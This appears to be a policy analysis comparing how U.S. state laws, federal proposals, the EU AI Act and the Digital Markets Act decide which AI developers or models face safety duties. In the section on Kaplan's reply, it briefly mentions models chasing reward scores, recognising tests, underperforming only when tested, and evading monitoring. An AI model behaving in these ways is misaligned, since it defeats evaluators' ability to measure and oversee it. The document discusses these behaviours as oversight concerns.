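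Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the test uses one cutoff, several cutoffs joined by a rule, or a score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance assess the process. This would add a check on the benchmarks' quality while keeping them secret, which makes it harder for developers to train towards them.

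A public definition may come from an executive order of 29 September, which gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". On the same day, Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord on safety checks. The accord commits companies to outside evaluation but sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

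Because this answer comes late, there is reason to look for a measure that developers can track during training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed one on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by developing a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

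Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in a text it had not seen. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, and a loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%. A loss of 0.76 means a typical probability of 47%.

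OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki argues that surprising abilities come mainly from pretraining and that later training draws them out. Benchmarks cover only the abilities that someone thought to test, and they soon become too easy, whereas loss has remained informative across model generations.

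Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses. Laboratories use different data, loss does not correspond to any task people care about, reasoning at length makes a model more capable without lowering its loss, and no one knows the lowest possible loss. As models approach that minimum, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability. PYMNTS adds that Pachocki named no initial limit or date, and that Microsoft's AI chief thinks scores from different laboratories can't be compared.

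Scores are hard to compare partly because models can use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss on it is 0.76 per token, for a total of 760. If another tokenizer divides the same text into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the average becomes 0.84. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but not the effect of training on different data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its graph may not correct for this.

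### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December, in the article that disclosed the training compute of Anthropic's models. His main objection was that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
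|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Larger pretrained models had scored better on Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that these scores are hard to interpret because the models have also become better at recognising tests.

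Kaplan also objected that a developer could distort its model's loss with little sacrifice, but not its score on a capability index. If a developer makes its model give one token in a hundred a probability 22,000 times too low, the average loss rises by 0.1, enough to turn 0.76 into 0.86. The developer could choose tokens that hardly matter to customers. To lower its index score without cheating on the tests, it would have to sell a model that is worse at programming and science. But it could also make its model underperform only during tests, and would lose little by doing so unless the testers could compare the results with those of the model that customers use.

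Instead of a loss limit, Kaplan proposed combining benchmarks of finished models (such as the index), direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and ongoing measurements of how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors would work inside the laboratories, and developers would wait for a period before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests, because Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" and conceded the point about reasoning. They differ over how central loss should be. The history of OpenAI's models gives each side some support. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later training. Since GPT-5.3, loss has been falling quickly again.

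### A gameable limit that may still be worth having

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, judged Pachocki's idea more favourably two days before Kaplan replied. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game the limit. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains it but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they would have to read training programs and data to find subtler ones. Even then, some cases would be unclear, such as a company that switches to predicting several tokens at once.

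Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is overhang, progress that developers make but do not use. While a limit is in force, researchers would keep finding better training methods. If the limit ended, or if someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

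They would still adopt the limit if a reasonable third party applied it, because it would slow development and a flawed standard can improve over time. The limit does not cover later training, which they see as a reason to add further limits. They think the difficulty of comparing laboratories is manageable because a third party could create a shared dataset. They would favour the rule much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

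### From limits on models to designation

This dispute is about limits on AI development, whereas designation decides who has duties. A crude measure does less harm in designation, because a mistake there only adds some reporting work instead of stopping a model. Overhang is also much less of a concern, because a designated developer can continue training and use what it learns.

The evidence about missed models applies fully here. Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, a loss cutoff of 0.89 would designate only GPT-4.5, and an index cutoff of 140 would designate only o1 and o3. Requiring both criteria would therefore designate none of the four, while requiring either would designate all but GPT-4o. The criteria also become available at different times. Developers can predict loss from scaling laws and measure it during pretraining, so a loss criterion could trigger early duties for some models,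 and the index could designate others after reinforcement learning.

Only part of Kaplan's combination could serve as a test for designation. A regulator could try to measure an index score, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of research. Auditors inside the laboratory and a delay before internal use are duties, and someone must first decide which companies they apply to. The speed-up of research is a property of a company more than of any one model, so a regulator using it as a test would have to assess the developer as well as the model.

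## Developer size, and tests that require both size and compute

Under entity-based regulation, a company has duties because of its own size or activities, whatever the properties of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this for frontier AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that combine this approach with a test based on a model's training compute. Under these laws, a developer has duties if it has trained a high-compute model, and heavier duties if it is also large.

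### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers have little to do with any model's properties. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Rules about how a company handles its high-compute models would not address either failure.

Models can also be dangerous in combination. A company's strongest model might be able to act on its own but contain no secret information about biological weapons, while a much weaker model does contain it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. A system that runs hundreds of small models in parallel could also be dangerous, even if none of them is near a compute cutoff.

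Model-based rules also need to define a new model, which is hard when developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update existing ones. Under a company-based rule, a developer could regularly report any major new capabilities it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions between those regular reports, whether it called them releases or updates.

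The United States regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, but approves drugs one by one. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how risk changes over time. What a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous. They think AI is more like banking, because a widely used system constantly faces new kinds of attack. The comparison fits open-weight models less well. Anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot monitor or correct those copies, so they are more like drugs.

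These arguments support putting duties on companies, but a law could do that and still designate companies by the models they train. For example, it might cover every developer that has trained one model with 10^26 FLOP and regulate all of that developer's risky activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a possible intermediate step. They prefer to designate companies by spending because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models, so legislators would have to revise the test less often.

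### Research spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The term refers to developing models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at about a human level or above. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Legislators could also count spending on compute alone, or use both spending tests and require developers to meet either one or both.

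A test based on AI spending would exclude a retailer with $50 billion in revenue and a $200 million AI budget but cover a laboratory that spent $1.5 billion and sold nothing. Because planned spending counts, the duties can begin before a large training run. The test also gives developers no reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, as they might if finding one led to designation.

Research spending is hard to count when it includes chips that last for several years. If a company buys $2.4 billion of chips and uses half their capacity for research, counting the full cost in the year of purchase puts its research spending at $1.2 billion, which exceeds the cutoff. Spreading the cost over the chips' five-year life puts it at $240 million a year. The sample definition doesn't specify which method applies. Accountants have long had rules for such purchases, so legislators could adopt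 one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that the test could miss dangerous developers. If the ability to help make biological weapons spreads to companies far behind the frontier, a $1 billion cutoff will exclude them. They admit they have no very good answer for regulating those companies, though they would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They argue that the leading companies would still need separate oversight because new kinds of risk would probably appear there first.

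### How revenue entered the state laws

In early July 2025, SB 53 still had a single threshold and covered any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month, records an amendment that also required annual revenue above $100 million. The committee wanted to avoid burdening smaller start-ups and took the figure from a proposal that Anthropic had just published.

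By September, legislators had raised the figure to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025) lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Developers that met only the compute criterion kept some duties, including a simpler report.

The July analysis presents the revenue condition as a response to Bommasani and colleagues, who had called compute an imperfect measure that might work best as an easy first filter. But revenue is a poor second test, because it indicates what a company can afford rather than how dangerous its models are.

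New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. The act also covered some smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

The 2026 amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced the spending condition with California's revenue condition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) do not mention distillation. Both states now apply the same size test, but a laboratory that spends heavily and sells nothing no longer counts as large in New York.

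Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. In *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026), McDonald Hopkins gives the same two cutoffs for the law and expects it to affect companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### The tests side by side

| Law or proposal | Compute criterion | Size criterion | Developers that meet only the compute criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates | Lighter duties |
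| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Lighter duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Lighter duties |
| ARI's blueprint | A model trained, or in training, with "at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations" | "at least $100 million in the past year on aggregate training of AI models" | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | More than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development, spent last year or planned for this year | Not covered |

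ARI's blueprint for a federal law, published in August 2026, limits the law to a handful of well-resourced developers. These developers would have to meet binding federal safety standards and undergo government examinations.

Congress may adopt the states' approach to size. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Its main duties would apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the two have since introduced one part of the draft as a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent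 audits and publish transparency reports.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published the same week as the draft, did not define its threshold. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that nobody can yet tell whether the proposal would protect start-ups or established companies. Audits and tests before release would make it more expensive for start-ups to enter the frontier tier, and the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

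### What the size condition does

California's SB 53, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly report to the state on risks from using their models internally.

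The size condition also affects enforcement. New York's civil penalties for breaking these rules, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of SB 315 from before the governor signed it, also limits civil penalties to large frontier developers and requires yearly independent audits only of them. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law in both states without facing these penalties.

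When a law requires developers to meet both a compute condition and a size condition, the size condition can only reduce the number with the heavier duties. The usual reason for including it is that compliance costs are a greater burden on small companies. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million cutoff and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. For now, though, the compute cutoff already excludes most start-ups. SB 53's author described the companies it covered as spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models.

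The size condition will matter more as computation gets cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price falls by a third each year, the same run will cost about $13 million in five years. Many more companies could then cross the compute cutoff, and the size condition would exempt the smaller ones. Whether that is safe depends on how dangerous a model trained with that much compute is by then.

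A size condition can also make it easier to lower the compute cutoff. Anthropic's proposal to lower the cutoff for large developers to 10^25 would cover efficient models from rich companies without adding duties for small ones. This is probably the best argument for combining the two criteria, though the lower cutoff would not apply to a dangerous model from a small company.

Revenue is a practical measure of size. Companies already calculate it and rarely want to hold it down, and officials can check it without learning how a model was trained. But the law counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI, as the newsletter post *More on SB 53* notes. An oil company with one model just above the compute cutoff would count as a large frontier developer, while a specialist laboratory with several much larger models might not.

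Revenue tests also take effect late. A developer that earned $200 million in 2026 and earns $2 billion in 2027 will not count as large until January 2028, because the states use the previous calendar year's revenue. Training expenditure rises earlier, but under ARI's test, a developer that stopped training new models would drop below $100 million within a year or so, even if millions of people still used its existing ones.

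### Affiliates and corporate groups

A company could try to avoid any size test by splitting into subsidiaries. If a developer divides $1.8 billion of research spending equally among three subsidiaries, each spends $600 million, which is below Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold of $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner, bankruptcy judges can pool related companies' assets and debts, and labour and banking law have tests for treating several companies as one. Since so few companies work at the frontier, they expect a sham division to be easy to spot.

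The state laws deal with the problem in their definitions by adding the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. SB 53 defines an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with no sales therefore counts as large if its parent company earns more than $500 million. This is more predictable than relying on a court to look behind the corporate structure after a dispute has begun.

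The rule depends on control, which the definition does not explain further. If a technology company owns 30% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips but does not control it, the company's revenue does not count. The laboratory may then have only the duties of a start-up, even though it has a rich company's resources.

SB 53's affiliate rule applies to revenue but not to compute. The law adds compute from later training to that of the original run when "the developer" modifies an existing model, so a company could argue that the two shouldn't be combined if one subsidiary trains a model and another continues training it. The New York State Senate's text makes this argument harder by defining a "person" to include a group acting in concert, and the Illinois General Assembly's text has the same wording.

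New York also requires large frontier developers to tell the state who owns them. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%. The list would help officials decide whose revenue to count, but a company that wrongly considers itself small would not file one, so officials would have to find its owners some other way.

### A laboratory without revenue

Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year and planned to sell nothing until it had built an AI system far more capable than people. Its compute use is not public, but the tests would give very different results for a similar company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $1.2 billion on research in a year, most of it on training.

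The laboratory would be a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois, but not a large one, because it has no revenue and no rich company controls it. It would have been large under New York's original test, and ARI's test and Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would both cover it.

The states' lighter tier would require little of this laboratory. The short public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, which the laboratory does not plan to do for years. Until then, it would mainly have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk. Only large developers must report on the risks of internal use, the duty that best fits the laboratory's situation.

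This gap does not follow from California's stated aims. Legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a laboratory that had trained such a model might be at the frontier. They also asked the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers, a term that would ordinarily include a company with $3 billion from investors.

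Legislators could close the gap by defining a large developer as one with either more than $500 million in revenue or more than $100 million in yearly training spending. Start-ups with little money would remain in the lighter tier. A well-funded laboratory could no longer avoid the heavier duties by delaying its first product, and would have to cut its research instead.

### A foreign developer of open-weight models

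The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American cutoff. V3 therefore did not make DeepSeek a frontier developer under any of the state laws, whatever its revenue.

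California's legislators accepted this kind of omission, acknowledging in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law. New York's original distillation clause could have covered some models trained with little compute, but only if their developer had also spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models.

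New York's law applies to any model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so being in China would not exempt DeepSeek if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment because it lets others use, modify and copy the model.

DeepSeek's size would then decide which duties it had, but revenue is a poor measure of an open-weight developer's influence because other companies can host the model and keep what customers pay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers. A model could therefore be used across the United States while its developer remained in the lighter tier and no other company had the heavier duties.

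The affiliate rule might bring DeepSeek into the heavier tier anyway. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek. If Liang controls both, the fund's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. State officials would then need the accounts of two private Chinese companies to apply the test, so revenue would lose much of its advantage of being easy to check.

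## A numerical presumption backed by a list of criteria in EU law

DeepSeek's V3 is below the EU's compute cutoff as well as the American ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but it also lets the European Commission designate a model below that figure because of what the model can do or how many people use it. The provider of a model above the figure can argue that the presumption is wrong for that model. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms, also combines figures with judgement and has a longer record of cases.

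### From the figure to the duties

The AI Act's extra duties apply only to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, such a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those. Training compute matters only as evidence for the first condition. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

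The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when and how a provider should notify the Commission. They do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider should estimate the total compute before it starts the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total. For example, a company that planned 9 × 10^24 operations and later decided to add 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would have to notify the Commission once it knew the total would pass the cutoff.

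The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so the provider cannot restart the count by releasing an update under a new name. The rule is looser for companies that modify someone else's model, which become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

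The Commission takes a similar approach to deciding which models are general-purpose in the first place. Under its guidelines' indicative test, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech is still excluded, even though it meets the test, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation, because several of its examples of models below 10^23 came from academics and non-profits that had trained them only for research.

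### Arguing against the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can also argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture and training data. It then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and give it access to the file.

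The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, so a provider cannot delay them by submitting a weak case. These duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

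Providers cannot use safeguards to rebut the presumption. The Commission's view is that a model still poses risks even if its provider shows that filters block every dangerous request, and that the filters are a way of meeting the provider's duties. If they could be used as a rebuttal, a company could avoid supervision by promising to do what supervisors would have required.

The provider can argue instead that its model is well behind the frontier. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission reads this as a level that rises as those models improve. Meta would have struggled to make this argument for Llama 3.1 in 2024, when few models were better, but a developer that used the same 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train an equally capable model in 2026 would find it much easier. The Commission also considers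 how far a model's compute exceeds the cutoff, so the argument is easier to make at 1.1 × 10^25 operations than at 10^26.

The right to contest the presumption makes the fixed threshold partly relative, since a model above it can escape the presumption because others have overtaken it. The Commission can still designate such a model later, using the list of criteria. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could read "most advanced" differently.

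Four of the five hypothetical developers, A, B, C and D, are above the EU's cutoff. C has a capability score of 60, compared with the leader's 92, so it could probably get its model released from the presumption. D, with 85, would find that harder. E used only 5 × 10^24 operations and has the weakest model, so the Commission could designate that model only if a great many people used it.

### The criteria below the figure

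Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designating a model by decision. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls for "an overall assessment" and gives several of the criteria as examples. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, also names the number of parameters and training compute. The European Commission mentions evaluations of what the model can do. The criteria from these sources fall into three groups.

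| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of parameters, quality or size of the training data, training compute |
| Capabilities | Results of evaluations, kinds of input and output, autonomy, scalability, access to tools |
| Reach | Number of business users, number of end users |

The inputs overlap heavily and add little information about a model that the Commission is considering because its compute is low. Evaluations and user numbers are more useful because they can show whether a model is efficient or popular.

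The criteria have no assigned weights, and the guidelines set out the procedure for designation but give no method for balancing them. Suppose one model below the cutoff matches the best in the world on tests but has 2,000 users, while another is mediocre but has 40 million. The Commission could designate either, both or neither, and the providers could not predict its decision.

One criterion has a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that threshold satisfies only this criterion, and the Commission still has to make the overall assessment.

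The Commission can open a case itself or respond to an alert from a scientific panel. *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions of Article 51. The Brussels Times reports in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that the panel has 60 independent experts and had first met by the time the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

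A provider whose model the Commission has designated using the list of criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* does not extend this right to models covered by the compute presumption, whose providers can argue against classification when they notify the Commission. If a model was at the frontier at that point, its provider has no equivalent way to seek reassessment once other models overtake it.

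Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but it is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model by decision. In the first known use of its investigatory powers under the Act, the Commission sent model providers formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about safety and security and others about copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

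### Counting a model's users

According to the European Commission (2025), its Joint Research Centre (JRC) asked outside experts how to apply parts of the Act, and their work informed the guidelines. The resulting studies do not represent the Commission's position. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines the criteria that concern users.

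Röttger and colleagues argue that popularity creates a different risk from capability. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one political side has little effect in any single conversation, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people used it, even if the model were not advanced. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think harms of this kind are almost certainly occurring already.

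A model's users can be hard to count. Röttger and colleagues would count people who send a model more than a set number of requests in a month. A company that runs a chatbot can easily count registered users this way and can roughly count others by internet address. But many businesses connect their own software to a model through an API, and a developer that counts API customers might record one user for an app that has a million.

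The study proposes adding together user figures from every company that gives people access to the model, including those that host somebody else's. This would suit open-weight developers such as DeepSeek. Some people would be counted twice, though Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. They reject surveys because few people know which version of a model they are using, and download counts because a download does not show how many people use the model afterwards.

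They leave both cutoffs open. A company might have to report once it had thousands of users, a cutoff they expect would cover hundreds of companies, while a model's reach might count towards designation only once it had millions of users. Nobody has good figures for the EU, so they suggest starting the reports several months before setting the cutoffs. They also leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

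Another problem is that the duties were written with other dangers in mind. Röttger and colleagues looked at a draft of the code of practice that providers can follow to comply with the Act, and found that its four main risks all came from advanced capabilities. The duty to protect a model's weights from theft, for example, does nothing about political bias. A provider could include tests for bias in its risk reports, so designating a model for its reach would have some use, but it would also impose duties that have little to do with the reason for designating it.

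### The figures in the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. It limits how far gatekeepers can favour their own products and requires them to let users move their data elsewhere. A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements. Article 3 gives figures for each, and a company that reaches the figures for a requirement is presumed to meet it.

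| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, OR an average market value of €75 billion in the last one; AND the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and consumers | 45 million monthly end users AND 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
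| An entrenched and durable position | Both user figures met in each of the last three financial years |

Apart from the choice between turnover and market value, a company must meet every threshold, so it can escape the test by missing one. Article 13 forbids the most obvious way of doing this, which is to split a service to get below the thresholds, and allows the Commission to designate companies that try. A marketplace with 60 million monthly users could not avoid designation by splitting into two apps with 30 million each.

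The Commission designated Facebook Marketplace under the DMA in 2023, and Meta then took steps to stop businesses from selling there. In April 2025, the Commission withdrew the designation because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. This looks like gaming, since Meta changed the figure that was easiest to change, but if the businesses really left, Meta also reduced the number of businesses that depended on Marketplace, which are the ones the DMA is meant to protect.

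### Companies that met the figures

The first designations, in September 2023, covered 22 services from six companies. The Commission did not designate another seven services that met the numerical thresholds. It immediately accepted the arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It investigated Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services (the Bing search engine, the Edge browser and the advertising business), and decided in February 2024 not to designate any of them. The exception therefore applied to about a quarter of the 29 services that met the thresholds, a large share given that the law describes it as applying "exceptionally".

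Apple and Microsoft had argued that their services were not important gateways, despite their many users. This is easy to believe of Bing, because Europeans search far more on Google, and a business that disappeared from Bing would lose few customers. Similarly, WhatsApp is much more popular than iMessage in most of Europe. A count of a service's users does not measure how much larger its rivals are.

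ByteDance made a similar argument for TikTok and lost. It met the financial threshold through its market value, which it said came mainly from its business in China. It also argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta, smaller than Facebook or Instagram, and that TikTok's users could easily use several networks at once. The Commission rejected these arguments without opening an investigation, and ByteDance sued.

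The EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. It held that ByteDance's worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, was evidence of ByteDance's financial strength and its potential to make money from those users. TikTok might have been a challenger when it arrived in 2018, but it had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram and had kept its position after Meta and YouTube launched competing video services. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

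ByteDance asked the court to suspend TikTok's designation while it considered the case, but the court's president refused in February 2024. TikTok's duties therefore began in March, as they did for the other gatekeepers.

### Services below the figures

The DMA also lets the Commission investigate a service that does not meet the numerical thresholds. It considers size, user numbers, network effects, the difficulty of switching to a competitor and the company's wider structure, again without fixed weights. In an early case, it investigated iPadOS, the software that runs Apple's tablets. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users and just short of the required 45 million end users, a number likely to increase. The Commission also found that both groups were locked in, and designated iPadOS in April 2024, almost eight months after opening the investigation.

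The AND test missed iPadOS because the platform fell slightly short of one threshold, though it far exceeded another. A weighted score would have caught it automatically, but would also have let a platform with few consumers qualify on business users alone. Investigators could avoid that problem by checking whether the platform mattered to both groups.

Cloud computing is a harder test of the list. On 18 November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). They are the two largest cloud services in the EU, with 30% and 25% of the European market respectively (TechRadar, *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*). Neither meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, probably because the thresholds suit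 services that consumers sign up for. Someone who shops on a website hosted by AWS depends on AWS without being its customer.

In June 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that it should designate both Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) explains that both services have large turnover and seem to have outpaced competitors in capacity and investment. Customers find it difficult and expensive to leave, and both services have held their market position for many years. Customers now also choose cloud providers partly for their AI tools, and the two companies appear to keep much of this new demand.

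Maruccia reports in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* that Amazon objected that the extra regulation could make Europe less competitive, while Microsoft objected that the Commission had overlooked the growing importance of Google's cloud and AI services. Microsoft's objection is harder to answer under a test that does not weight its criteria. Google Cloud has 14% of the world market, compared with 21% for Azure and 28% for AWS, so there is a case for designating only Amazon and Microsoft. But no published rule puts the line between 14% and 21%, and a company just above the line can reasonably ask why it was drawn there.

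The Commission had not made a final decision by 30 November 2026, though CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cites two people who expected it to designate both services within weeks. The Commission has missed the DMA's 12-month target for such investigations. If it designates the companies in December, they will have six months to comply, so the duties will begin about 19 months after the investigation began.

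### Delay, litigation and the models nobody reports

The numerical presumption was much faster than the iPadOS investigation. Companies had to report their figures by early July 2023, the Commission designated them in September, and their duties began in March 2024, about eight months after the reports. The iPadOS investigation alone took about eight months, and Apple then had six more months to comply.

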